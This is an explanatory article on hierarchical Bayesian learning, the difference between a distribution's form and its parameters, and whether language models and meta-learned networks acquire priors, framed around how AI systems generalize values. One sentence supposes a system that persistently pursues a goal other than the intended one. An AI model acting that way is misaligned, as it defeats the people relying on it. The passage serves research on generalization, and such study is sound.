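# Form and parameters in value generalization: what AI systems carry into new situations and what they get wrong

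## What does it mean to learn the form of a distribution separately from its parameters?

Value generalization means applying goals, norms and preferences in situations other than the ones in which a person or machine learned them. A value here is a consideration that counts for or against an option, such as honesty or privacy. A norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a certain kind of situation, for instance that doctors do not repeat what their patients tell them. Developers train AI systems on a limited range of situations, and people then use the systems in others. Some of these situations are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training conditions, and only some values carry over to them.

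One possible explanation borrows a distinction from statistics. The form of a distribution is the family it belongs to or, more loosely, the set of variables and relations that matter in a problem. The parameters are the numbers that complete the form, such as a mean, a threshold or a trade-off rate. For example, a traveler has the right form but lacks a parameter if they know that a restaurant tip depends on the bill and the service, but not whether ten or twenty percent is usual in the country.

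Hierarchical Bayesian models make the distinction exact. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the data. In an ordinary Bayesian model the prior is fixed in advance, but in a hierarchical one the learner infers the prior for each new case from many earlier cases. Kemp (2008), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, uses medications to show why this helps. Someone who has studied ten medications should have expectations about the eleventh. Ten separate models would provide no such expectations, while a single model of medications in general would lose the fact that the third is the one that causes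 headaches. A model with two levels keeps both the facts about each medication and the expectations about new ones.

### Bags of marbles

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 described a stack of bags filled with marbles. Somebody empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. Out of a new bag comes one black marble. By itself this is thin evidence about the bag, yet most people would now bet that the rest of it is black. Goodman called the belief behind the bet, that each bag in the stack is uniform in color, an overhypothesis. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use the word for any abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses a learner considers at a more concrete level. They also built a model that acquires such knowledge from the marbles alone.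 It has three layers:

| Layer | Symbol | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from bag i | yᵢ | yᵢ ~ Multinomial(nᵢ, θᵢ): nᵢ independent draws from the bag's mix |
| Color mix of bag i (local parameters) | θᵢ | θᵢ ~ Dirichlet(αβ) |
| The stack as a whole (population parameters) | α, β | α ~ Exponential with mean λ; β ~ Dirichlet(1), which treats all average mixes as equally likely |

The Dirichlet is a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one, such as the mix of colors in a bag. β is the average mix across the stack, and α controls how close each bag's mix is to that average. When α is small, nearly every bag is all one color, and β only determines how many bags are black and how many are white. When α is large, every bag has close to the average mix.

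With two colors, and with α and β known, the learner's expected share of black in a bag after k black marbles in n draws is (k + αβ₁) / (n + α), where β₁ is the average share of black in the stack. The prior works like α imaginary marbles drawn earlier, αβ₁ of them black. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical generalization*, which uses coins, calls these "virtual flips". For one draw that comes up black, the formula becomes

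(1 + αβ₁) / (1 + α).

In a stack of nearly uniform bags, half of them black, with α = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.5, drawing one black marble from a new bag raises the expected share of black in that bag from 0.50 to 1.05 / 1.1, or 0.95. In a stack of mixed bags with α = 10 and β₁ = 0.25, the same draw raises it only from 0.25 to 3.5 / 11, or 0.32. A learner with the mixed stack would need to draw 155 black marbles in a row to reach an expectation of 0.95. Neither learner has made a mistake; they differ only in what they learned from earlier bags.

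People reason in much the same way. In *The use of statistical heuristics in everyday inductive reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues asked 46 students to imagine exploring a little-known island and meeting men of the Barratos tribe who were brown-skinned and obese. Some students read about one such man, others about three or twenty. They then estimated what percentage of Barratos men were brown-skinned and what percentage were obese. For skin color, the most common answer was 100 percent, even after a single case. The obesity estimates were far lower and rose with the number of cases. Thirty-one students justified their color estimate by saying that members of a tribe share a skin color, and 31 justified their obesity estimate by saying that body weight varies within a tribe. The five who thought the tribe was uniform in body weight estimated obesity at 79 percent on average,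 compared with 53 percent among those who expected variety.

Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 members from each of 20 invented tribes. In half the tribes everyone was brown, and in the other half everyone was white. Obesity rates within tribes were 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. After one obese, brown member of a new tribe, the model's expected share of brown members was 0.99, but it took many obese members before the model predicted that most of the tribe was obese. Kemp and colleagues also tested a version with α and β₁ fixed at their prior means, 1 and 0.5. The 20 earlier tribes did not affect this version's predictions, and the formula gave (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 0.75 for both traits.

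The match is good, but the students had never seen twenty tribes. The researchers chose those data to stand in for a lifetime of experience, so the comparison shows that people use overhypotheses but not how they acquired them. An experiment with small children tests the learning more directly. Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up kinds of object, showing them two examples of each kind that matched in shape but differed in size, color and texture. After eight weeks, when the children heard a new name for a new object, they extended it to an object of the same shape 70 percent of the time, and 65 percent in a repeat of the experiment. Children do not normally do this at 19 months. The model of Kemp and colleagues learns the same preference from the same eight objects. It fits less well when the experimenters grouped the objects without naming them. Those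 children failed to generalize to new kinds, but the model predicts that they would succeed if they understood which objects belonged together.

Goodman's example has a further ambiguity that matters in unfamiliar conditions. A learner who has seen only all-black and all-white bags might conclude that each bag is uniform in color, or that each bag is either all black or all white. Both conclusions fit every marble so far. If a green marble then comes out of a new bag, a learner with the more general belief expects the rest of the bag to be green, while a learner with the narrower one has no basis for a prediction. Kemp and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing for more colors and shapes than occur in training, and by making the strong assumption that the model can recognize a new color as a color. When an AI system meets a new kind of situation, much of the difficulty may lie in recognizing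 it as a case of something familiar.

### Choosing a form, and where the levels lie

In the marble model the learner only ever adjusts numbers. The Dirichlet family itself is never in question. Curve fitting shows how a learner can choose the form as well. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, describe a hierarchy with particular curves such as y = 2x + 3 at the bottom. Above them sit families of curves, such as straight lines, quadratics and cubics, and above those the choice between building curves from polynomials and building them from sine waves. To score a family, the learner does not look only at its best curve. It averages over all of them:

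P(data | family) = ∫ P(data | parameters, family) P(parameters | family) d(parameters).

One can learn a form separately from its parameters in the sense that the integral removes the parameters and leaves the support for the family. The integral also favors simpler families, because a flexible family contains many curves that fit badly and lower its average. With few data points, straight lines have the higher probability, and more complex families overtake them only as evidence accumulates. Henderson and colleagues generated data from a cubic polynomial with added noise and found that, at the top level, sine waves had the higher probability at first. The learner reasoned correctly but favored the wrong form because it had seen too little data.

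The same example shows that the boundary between form and parameters is relative. The degree of the polynomial is part of the form for someone fitting a quadratic, but one more number to estimate for someone choosing among polynomials. Similarly, α is a parameter of the stack, but when it is 0.1 the learner expects bags at one extreme or the other, and when it is 10 the learner expects bags clustered around the average. A parameter at one level thus sets the form of expectations at the level below. Kemp accepts that there is room for debate about how to divide knowledge into levels.

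A hierarchical model also cannot learn all of its own assumptions. Henderson and colleagues fix in advance the hypotheses at the highest level and the probabilities that link each level to the next. In the marble model, the modelers set λ to 1, choose the Dirichlet family and assume that the draws are independent. Kemp describes such background assumptions as "always present but never shown" in the diagrams of his models.

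The line between form and parameters depends on how one describes the system, which makes it risky to claim that a system has "the right form and the wrong parameters". Ignoring a consideration is formally the same as giving it a weight of zero, so every failure could be redescribed as a matter of parameters. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) raise a version of this point in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a review of how people learn what causes what. They ask why anyone would learn which variables are connected instead of estimating every possible connection at once, and answer that ruling out most connections lets a learner draw stronger conclusions from limited data. The distinction is therefore useful even though one can always redraw it. For values, the useful distinction is between which considerations bear on a choice and how much each one counts. A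 practical way to test whether a system takes a consideration into account is to change only that consideration and see whether the system's behavior changes at all.

### Three kinds of error

With the levels fixed, a learner can go wrong in three places. One is the local parameters, such as the proportion of black marbles in a particular bag. In the stack of mixed bags, α is 10 and a quarter of all marbles are black. If a learner who knows this draws one black marble from a bag that is 60 percent black, it estimates that the bag is 32 percent black. The estimate is wrong because one marble is not much evidence about a bag. Drawing more marbles from the same bag slowly corrects the error. After 100 draws, 60 of them black, the estimate is 57 percent.

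A learner who has seen only uniform bags comes to the same stack with α = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.5, draws one black marble and estimates the proportion of black at 0.95. This learner has the wrong population parameters. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) reports an error of this kind in people's predictions of how long pharaohs reigned. Within any one bag the marble learner recovers quickly, because an α of 0.1 gives the prior expectation only the weight of a tenth of a marble. After 20 draws with 5 black, the estimate is down to 0.25. But unless the learner also revises α, it will make the same mistake with the next bag. The opposite error takes more draws to correct. Someone who expects mixed bags and draws 20 black marbles from an entirely black one still estimates the proportion at only 0.75.

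The form is wrong when the learner's model leaves out something that matters. Suppose someone filled the bags with the black marbles on top and the white ones underneath. The model treats draws as independent and has no variable for depth, so no values of α and β can represent this arrangement. A learner who draws from the top keeps getting black marbles and becomes more confident in a false conclusion. Ambuehl and colleagues give the everyday example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. Ten more Decembers of data would only make the firm's estimate more precise, even though the effect may not exist.

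These errors can't be distinguished from a single wrong answer. An estimate of 0.95 for a mixed bag could come from a bad α, an unlucky run of draws or a layered bag. The errors differ in how they respond to further evidence. More draws from the bag correct a local error, and experience with more bags corrects the population parameters. A wrong form persists through both until the learner considers a new variable or a new family.

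### When abstract knowledge comes first

In the model, a learner can learn about bags in general without first getting to know several bags well. The quantity given earlier, (1 + αβ₁) / (1 + α), is also the probability that a second marble from a bag is black when the first one was. If half the marbles in the stack are black, two marbles from one bag match 95 percent of the time when α is 0.1 and 55 percent of the time when α is 10. Pairs from the same bag are therefore direct evidence about α, but a single marble from a bag is not, because it is black with probability β₁ whatever α is.

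Kemp and colleagues tested how a model's estimates change when 64 marbles are divided among different numbers of bags. Given 32 marbles from each of two single-color bags, the model's estimates became certain for those two bags but stayed uncertain for the stack the bags came from. Given two marbles from each of 32 single-color bags, its estimates were fairly certain for both the individual bags and the stack. In a third test, the model was again given 32 pairs, but 22 were mixed, five were all black and five were all white. Its estimates were then more certain for the stack than for any single bag in it.

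Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) named this effect the blessing of abstraction in *Learning a Theory of Causality*. They simulated an ideal learner that observed 50 small causal systems and had to infer the causal structure of each one and the general principles of causation they shared, choosing among 691 candidate theories. In most runs, it found the right theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations per system, it did as well as a learner with the correct theory built in. Learning was very slow when the same total evidence came from only five systems, or when nothing in the data marked which events came from outside intervention.

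People do not always learn abstract knowledge faster than specific knowledge. Abstract knowledge draws on evidence from every case, which gives it a larger effective sample, but Gershman (2017), in *On the blessing of abstraction*, points out that this advantage shrinks when the cases vary widely around what they have in common. Specific knowledge also has an advantage, because fewer random steps separate it from the data. Gershman got people to learn the abstract level quickly in one version of an experiment and slowly in another by changing how widely the cases varied.

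A system that learns values from a few examples in each of many settings is well placed to learn what the settings share, but may still learn little about any one of them. If the settings differ greatly in their norms, it will learn even the shared part slowly. This describes ideal learners, which neural networks may or may not resemble. Some researchers do interpret meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from few examples, as a kind of hierarchical Bayesian inference.

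### From marbles to values

An assistant might learn how to handle confidential information from many workplaces, each of which corresponds to a bag. How strict one office is about sharing a client's name is a local parameter. The average strictness of offices, and how much offices differ, are population parameters. The form is the knowledge that the client's wishes, the recipient's role and the risk of harm all bear on whether to share. If the assistant moved to a hospital in another country, it might misjudge how strict the hospital is, or be too sure that one nurse's habits are the rule for everyone. It might also miss that a patient's family has a standing there that it never has in an office, which would be an error of form.

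People might call any of these assistants "miscalibrated", a word with two meanings that are easily confused. Probability calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The marble learner who brings α = 0.1 to the mixed stack is badly calibrated in this sense. After one black marble, it gives the next one a 95 percent chance of being black, when the true figure is 32 percent. A weight error is considering the right things but giving them the wrong value weights, where a value weight is how much a consideration counts when considerations conflict. An assistant that lets confidentiality prevail over a serious risk to a third party makes a weight error even if it estimates the risk accurately. Another assistant might balance the two correctly and still be far too confident that the risk is small. Ambuehl and colleagues draw a related distinction between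 the accuracy of people's numerical probabilities, within a model that is already correct, and their grasp of which variables affect which.

The hypothesis is that, in unfamiliar conditions, AI systems tend to get the form of a value right but its parameters wrong. If so, most of their mistakes outside training should come from giving the right considerations the wrong weights or misplacing thresholds, and a modest number of examples from the new setting should usually correct them. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a system that ignores a consideration it ought to respond to, or one that skillfully pursues some other goal and keeps doing so however many of these examples it receives.

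## What do people get wrong when they know the form but not the parameters?

In the best-known case of people having the right form but the wrong parameters, undergraduates predicted how long pharaohs reigned. The question was part of an experiment in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict a total from one partial observation. One group of 208 predicted the box-office gross of movies, the length of poems, men's life spans, the reigns of pharaohs and the length of marriages. A second group of 142 predicted movie run times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, waiting times on the telephone and, again, the length of marriages. For each quantity, each student saw one of five values. In the pharaoh question, the student read that a pharaoh had ruled for 1, 3, 7, 11 or 23 years so far, and predicted how long he would rule in total.

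### The best guess for each form

Call the observed amount t and the unknown total T. If the observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total, its likelihood is 1/T for every total larger than t. Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of the posterior as the best guess, written t\*, so that the true total is as likely to lie above the guess as below it. The rule for finding t\* depends on the family of the prior:

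| Family | Prior for the total T | Best guess t\* | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (a bell curve) | mean μ, standard deviation σ | no simple formula: near μ when t is small, slightly above t when t is large | life spans, movie run times |
| Power law (many small values, a few huge ones) | proportional to T^(−γ) | 2^(1/γ) × t | movie grosses, poem lengths |
| Erlang (a hump with a long tail) | proportional to T × e^(−T/b) | t + b ln 2 | reigns of pharaohs, House terms |

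Life spans have a mean of about 75 years, so 75 is a sensible guess for how long a man of 18, 39 or 51 will live. The best guess for a movie's total gross is about one and a half times what it has made so far, or $60 million for a movie that has made $40 million and $9 million for one that has made $6 million. If we applied the movie rule to people, we would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112.

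The Erlang rule adds the same amount whatever t is. The factor T in the prior cancels the 1/T in the likelihood, leaving an exponential distribution for the remaining time. A pharaoh in the twentieth year of his reign should therefore have as many years ahead of him as one in his second.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared the students' median answers with best guesses computed from real data, including 5,302 movies and 126 pharaohs. For life spans, run times, grosses, poems and House terms, they found the two indistinguishable. The answers for cakes were also close, even though baking times follow no simple distribution. They dropped marriages because 52 percent of the students answered that marriages last forever. For time on hold, where experts disagree about the true distribution, they used the answers to infer which distribution the students assumed. A power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best,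 which means people expect the total wait to be about a third longer than the wait so far.

### The pharaohs

The students' answers about pharaohs followed the Erlang rule but were too high. In a follow-up, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. The median of an Erlang distribution is about 1.68 times b, so 30 years corresponds to b = 17.9. The historical value of b is about 9.34, which gives a median reign of just under 16 years. With b = 17.9, the Erlang rule's predictions closely matched the original group's answers.

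For a pharaoh 11 years into his reign, the students' parameter gives 11 + 17.9 × 0.693 = 23.4 years, and the historical parameter gives 11 + 9.34 × 0.693 = 17.5 years. The table compares both with the predictions of someone who has the wrong form and treats pharaohs like movies, with errors in brackets.

| Years ruled so far | Right form and parameter (t + 6.5) | Right form, wrong parameter (t + 12.4) | Wrong form (1.5 × t) |
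|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 13.4 (+5.9) | 1.5 (−6.0) |
| 3 | 9.5 | 15.4 (+5.9) | 4.5 (−5.0) |
| 7 | 13.5 | 19.4 (+5.9) | 10.5 (−3.0) |
| 11 | 17.5 | 23.4 (+5.9) | 16.5 (−1.0) |
| 23 | 29.5 | 35.4 (+5.9) | 34.5 (+5.0) |

The wrong parameter produces an error of about 5.9 years at every t, while the error from the wrong form ranges from six years too few to five years too many. At 11 years the wrong form gives the better answer, and at 23 years the two errors are nearly the same size. Someone who saw only the answers at 11 and 23 years would draw the wrong conclusion about who understands reigns better.

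Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy. Few of them knew much about pharaohs, but they knew roughly how long modern monarchs reign, and that death and succession end a reign. The same causes probably ended reigns in ancient Egypt, so the analogy supplies the right form. The students may also have known that people died younger then, but shortened their estimates too little. This would explain why their answers about pharaohs were further off and more varied than their other answers. The account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One test would have been to ask the same students about modern kings and queens.

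### Recognizing a parameter error

The pharaohs suggest three tests that apply to other learners too.

The *shape test* is whether the answers change with the circumstances in the way the right answers do. Answers can pass even if the size of the error varies. Someone who doubles a movie's gross when they should multiply it by 1.5 is $3 million too high at $6 million and $20 million too high at $40 million, but their guesses still rise in proportion to the gross, as they should. The test requires several observations under different conditions and some knowledge of what the right answers look like.

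The *substitution test* is to put the learner's own parameter into the right form and see whether it reproduces the learner's answers. The parameter has to be measured separately from those answers, because a flexible enough form can be fitted to almost any answers. The direct question about typical reigns provided that separate measurement.

The *correction test* is whether a few local observations shrink the error. Suppose a student gives their belief about b the weight of two observed reigns, then reads about four real ones of average length. Their estimate of b falls from 17.9 to (2 × 17.9 + 4 × 9.34) / 6 = 12.2, and the error in their predictions falls from 5.9 years to 2.0. A student who multiplies could revise their multiplier after reading about the same reigns, but no single multiplier is right, because the correct one is 7.5 for a pharaoh in his first year and 1.3 for one in his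 twenty-third.

The 2006 study supports the first two of these for pharaohs. It did not include the correction test, since each student saw one unfinished reign and never learned how long any reign had lasted.

### Objections to the human evidence

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) pointed out that the close match holds for averages over many people. They proposed that each person remembers only a few instances of a kind of event, perhaps two, and that people seem to know the whole distribution only when researchers pool their answers. In the shape test, each student answered one question about pharaohs, so the Erlang pattern appears only in the group's combined answers.

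Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, replied with a method called iterated learning, in which a person's answer to one question generates the next. If someone predicts a reign of 40 years, the next question mentions a pharaoh who has ruled for a random time under 40 years. In theory, if people draw their answers at random from their posterior, the answers eventually settle into their prior distribution. The results contradicted the few-instances model, which predicts a very different outcome, and Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge of everyday quantities.

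Other critics object to how researchers choose tasks and models. People judge well whether a tower of blocks will fall, yet they make systematic errors about balance beams, which obey the same physics. If most studies used tasks like the first, people would look better than they are. The choice of model matters because the best guesses above assume that an observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total. But people's favorite line of a poem is often its first or last, and movies earn most of their money early. More realistic assumptions change the best guesses, and students who looked optimal may have been overestimating.

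The pharaoh question is open to the same objection. It mentions a date, and any given date is more likely to fall within a long reign than a short one. Allowing for this raises the best guess for a pharaoh who has reigned for 11 years from 17.5 years to about 21, which removes more than half of the students' apparent error. It also means that the right answers no longer rise by exactly one year for every year already served. The follow-up result still holds, because 30 years is nearly double the historical figure for a typical reign, however the pharaoh in the question was chosen. The evidence that students overestimated reigns is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had exactly the right form.

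The size of the error also depends on how it is measured. In the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs*, Lewandowsky describes the students' answers as capturing the historical reigns surprisingly well. For a pharaoh 23 years into his reign, the students' parameter makes the predicted total only 20 percent too long. But the first 23 years are already known, and the same error makes the predicted remaining years 92 percent too long.

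### The same questions for language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used iterated learning to put the same questions to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. They ran 100 chains of 12 questions for each of six everyday quantities, including the length of pharaohs' reigns. The most common values in GPT-4's final answers matched those from people. For pharaohs, however, the full distribution differed, and Zhu and Griffiths judged GPT-4's predictions more appropriate than people's. They had access only to published graphs of the human results, so they compared the two by eye and gave no value of b for GPT-4.

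This is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions, because pharaohs are probably familiar to GPT-4. Its training text likely includes many lists of their reigns, whereas the students had to rely on analogy.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that iterated learning can produce a "false prior" when a model gives nearly the same answer every time instead of sampling from a range. In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4o mini predicted the same share of heads in future flips as in the flips it had seen. A chain of such answers drifts to all heads or all tails, which wrongly suggests a prior that every coin is completely biased. Cui and Yu recommend starting chains from different values and checking whether they end in the same place. The life expectancy chains did so for all six models tested, but the study did not include a question about pharaohs.

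Even that check can make a wrong parameter look much better than it is. Suppose a model's prior for reigns has the students' parameter, 17.9, and the model always answers with its median guess, t + 12.4. On average, each answer is half the previous one plus 12.4, so from any starting point the chain settles at an average of 24.8 years. That is much closer to the historical average of about 18.7 years than the average under the model's prior, which is 35.8 years.

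In separate work, researchers asked GPT-4 the 2006 questions for every whole number of years from 1 to 23 and fitted the same three families to its answers. For pharaohs, the best fit was a Gaussian with a mean of 22.1 years and a standard deviation of 13.7, rather than an Erlang. Under that prior, the best guesses for pharaohs who have ruled for 1, 11 and 23 years are about 12, 21 and 30 years. These guesses are 4.5 years too high after 1 year of rule and less than one year too high after 23, so GPT-4 has the wrong form on the shape test. But the Gaussian has an advantage when the families are compared for fit, because it has two adjustable parameters and the Erlang has only one. GPT-4's answers about pharaohs may be nearer the truth than the students' were, but they don't show that it has the right form.

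Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) have since extended the approach to social judgments in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They treat a model's stereotypes as a prior and infer it from the probabilities the model assigns to answers when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it.

More recent models have been given a similar correction test, with scientific measurements instead of reigns. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the names of the variables in 20 datasets and asked for numerical predictions. The typical error was 66 percent without examples and between 29 and 35 percent with five examples, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the names convey the likely form and direction of a relationship but not its precise parameters. Part of the improvement would have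 happened without the names, since any learner can infer the rough size of the numbers from five examples. But the best conventional statistical models, which saw the same examples without the names, still had errors of 39 to 49 percent.

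## Do neural networks learn at two levels in this sense?

A neural network has only weights, with no built-in α or β, and training adjusts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the network's error. Even so, there is good reason to expect a network trained on many related tasks to behave like the marble learner.

Suppose a network learns to predict coin flips, and every training sequence comes from a new coin with its own bias. Remembering any one coin is useless. The network can only learn what the coins have in common, which is how their biases vary. Training minimizes log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened, measured in bits. The lowest possible expected loss belongs to the Bayesian predictor that knows how biases vary and updates on the flips so far. Any other predictor Q does worse by a fixed amount:

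expected loss of Q = expected loss of Bayes + D(Bayes ‖ Q).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictors agree and positive otherwise. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network's predictions toward the Bayesian ones, whatever happens inside it.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one on coins that land heads either 20 or 80 percent of the time, and another on coins for which every bias was equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the ideal forecast for the next flip is a 0.80 chance of heads for the first kind of coin and 11/12, or about 0.92, for the second. On new 20-or-80 coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the two exact Bayesian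 predictors.

Like any hierarchical model, such a network starts with some assumptions it cannot learn. These come from its architecture and training method. As Baxter (2020) points out in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a learner that looks for a small set of features to use in every task will do badly if no such set exists.

### A shared starting point

The most explicit link between network training and hierarchical Bayes concerns model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Write w₀ for the starting weights and wⱼ for the weights after adapting to task j. One round of training has four steps:

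1. Draw several tasks and a few examples of each.
2. For each task, start from w₀ and take one or a few gradient steps on the examples. A single step gives wⱼ = w₀ − η∇Lⱼ(w₀), where Lⱼ is the error on the examples and η is the step size.
3. Measure the error of each wⱼ on fresh examples from the same task.
4. Move w₀ slightly in the direction that lowers the average of these errors, discard the wⱼ and begin again with new tasks.

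The starting weights don't have to perform any task well. They only have to be a good place to start.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that w₀ acts as the mean of a prior. For linear regression with squared error the argument is exact. With inputs X and targets y, a fixed number of gradient steps from w₀ ends at the weights w that minimize

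‖y − Xw‖² + (w − w₀)ᵀQ⁻¹(w − w₀).

The first term is the error on the examples, and the second penalizes moving away from the starting weights. A Bayesian who assumes Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior centered on w₀ with covariance Q would get the same weights by taking the peak of the posterior (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), so stopping early has the same effect as having that prior.

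In the simplest case, each task is to estimate one number. Suppose w₀ is 10, the step size is 0.1, and the only example from a new task has the value 20. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 20.

| Gradient steps | Estimate | Number of observations the equivalent prior is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 0.14 |

The last column plays the role of α in the marble model.

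That covers adaptation to one task. The updates to w₀ correspond to empirical Bayes, which means estimating a prior from many cases by choosing the one that makes their data most probable. Here the quantity to maximize would be

∏ⱼ ∫ p(dataⱼ | wⱼ) p(wⱼ | w₀) dwⱼ.

MAML replaces each integral with the value at a single point, the wⱼ that the gradient steps reach. In the linear case that point is the MAP estimate, so MAML is empirical Bayes with a point estimate.

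Even here, MAML only partly matches the marble learner. The marble learner infers both the average mix and how much bags vary, but MAML learns only the center, w₀. The step size, the number of steps and the inputs determine the spread, Q. If the new task in the example had five observations of 20 instead of one, a single step would have gone halfway, to 15, as though the prior counted as five observations instead of nine. A real prior doesn't change with the sample size. Grant and colleagues point out that one could also learn a matrix that scales the steps, and the training tasks would then shape the spread too.

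The equivalence weakens further in a deep network, which is nonlinear. Stopping early still keeps the adapted weights near w₀, but the stopping point need not be the maximum of any posterior, and there is no general formula for the prior. Grant and colleagues describe the stopping point as the mode of an "implicit posterior", a claim that is hard to disprove because they apply it to every point at which the descent could stop.

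Their experiment with sine waves is better evidence. They meta-trained a network on waves of different amplitudes and phases, gave it ten points from a new wave, and sampled curves from an approximate posterior. All the curves were sinusoidal, and they varied more when the points were less informative. The network behaved as if it had learned the form and was uncertain about the parameters, but the new waves came from the same range as the training waves. On a standard image test, a version of MAML with a better approximation to the integral scored 49.4 percent and the original scored 48.7, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The Bayesian reading therefore brought no clear practical gain on that test.

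Researchers can also use meta-learning to instill a chosen prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, start from a Bayesian model, draw many artificial languages from its prior and meta-train a network on them. Success would show that a network can acquire a chosen prior, but not that ordinary training produces one. A 2026 *Comment* on the paper cites work with a rival explanation in its title, that meta-learning instills "neural mechanisms rather than Bayesian priors".

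### Prompts as evidence

Language models can also adapt with no gradient steps at all. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", and its network weights stayed the same throughout. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, such as the usual layout of a short biography. It learned to do this in training, because predicting the next word of a document requires working out what kind of document it is. In symbols,

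p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like training documents. A biography moves from a person's nationality to their occupation, whereas a prompt that lists examples jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unusual format removes. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept appeared in training, so it explains how a model selects a familiar concept but doesn't guarantee that it can learn a new one. Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, proved a related result for networks that compress the past into a running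 summary. On a class of linear tasks with Gaussian noise, their predictions approach the Bayesian optimum.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the theory on language models. Suppose someone has seen 50 flips of a coin and must forecast flip 51 and flip 100. If the order of flips doesn't matter, the two forecasts should be equal. The forecast for flip 100 should also stay the same on average if the forecaster first invents flips 51 to 99, because invented flips add no information. Any Bayesian who treats the flips as interchangeable must satisfy this condition, called the martingale property.

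The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most of them passed when they generated 25 coin flips after seeing 50 real ones, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and diseases that was written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

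The evidence is good against exact Bayesian updating but weaker against the idea of two levels, because someone who updates carelessly can still know which variables matter. Small errors also add up over long runs. A model that departs from Bayes at one step in a hundred will do so at least once in 22 percent of 25-step runs and 63 percent of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short for this reason, and some models failed those too. Most text is not a list of interchangeable items, so a model trained on text might reasonably give some weight to order. The tested models are also several generations old.

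### Learning a family or a list

Whether a network follows a Bayesian predictor also depends on which predictor we compare it with. For example, a network could be trained on many sequences from just two coins, with 20 and 80 percent chances of heads, in a world where every bias is equally common. After 60 heads in 100 flips, a predictor that has memorized the two coins forecasts a 0.80 chance of heads on the next flip, because the 80 percent coin is by far the better match. A predictor that has learned the general family of coins forecasts 61/102, or about 0.60. Both follow Bayes' rule, but the memorizing predictor does better in training and worse on a new coin.

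Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sets of such tasks, including drawing colored balls from urns. Networks trained on few urns ended up close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on many stayed closer to the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers, networks generalized at first, then switched to memorizing with further training. Wider networks memorized more.

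To explain this, they added another Bayesian level. Their model treats the network as a weighted average of the two predictors, and the log odds of memorizing over generalizing are

γN^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK.

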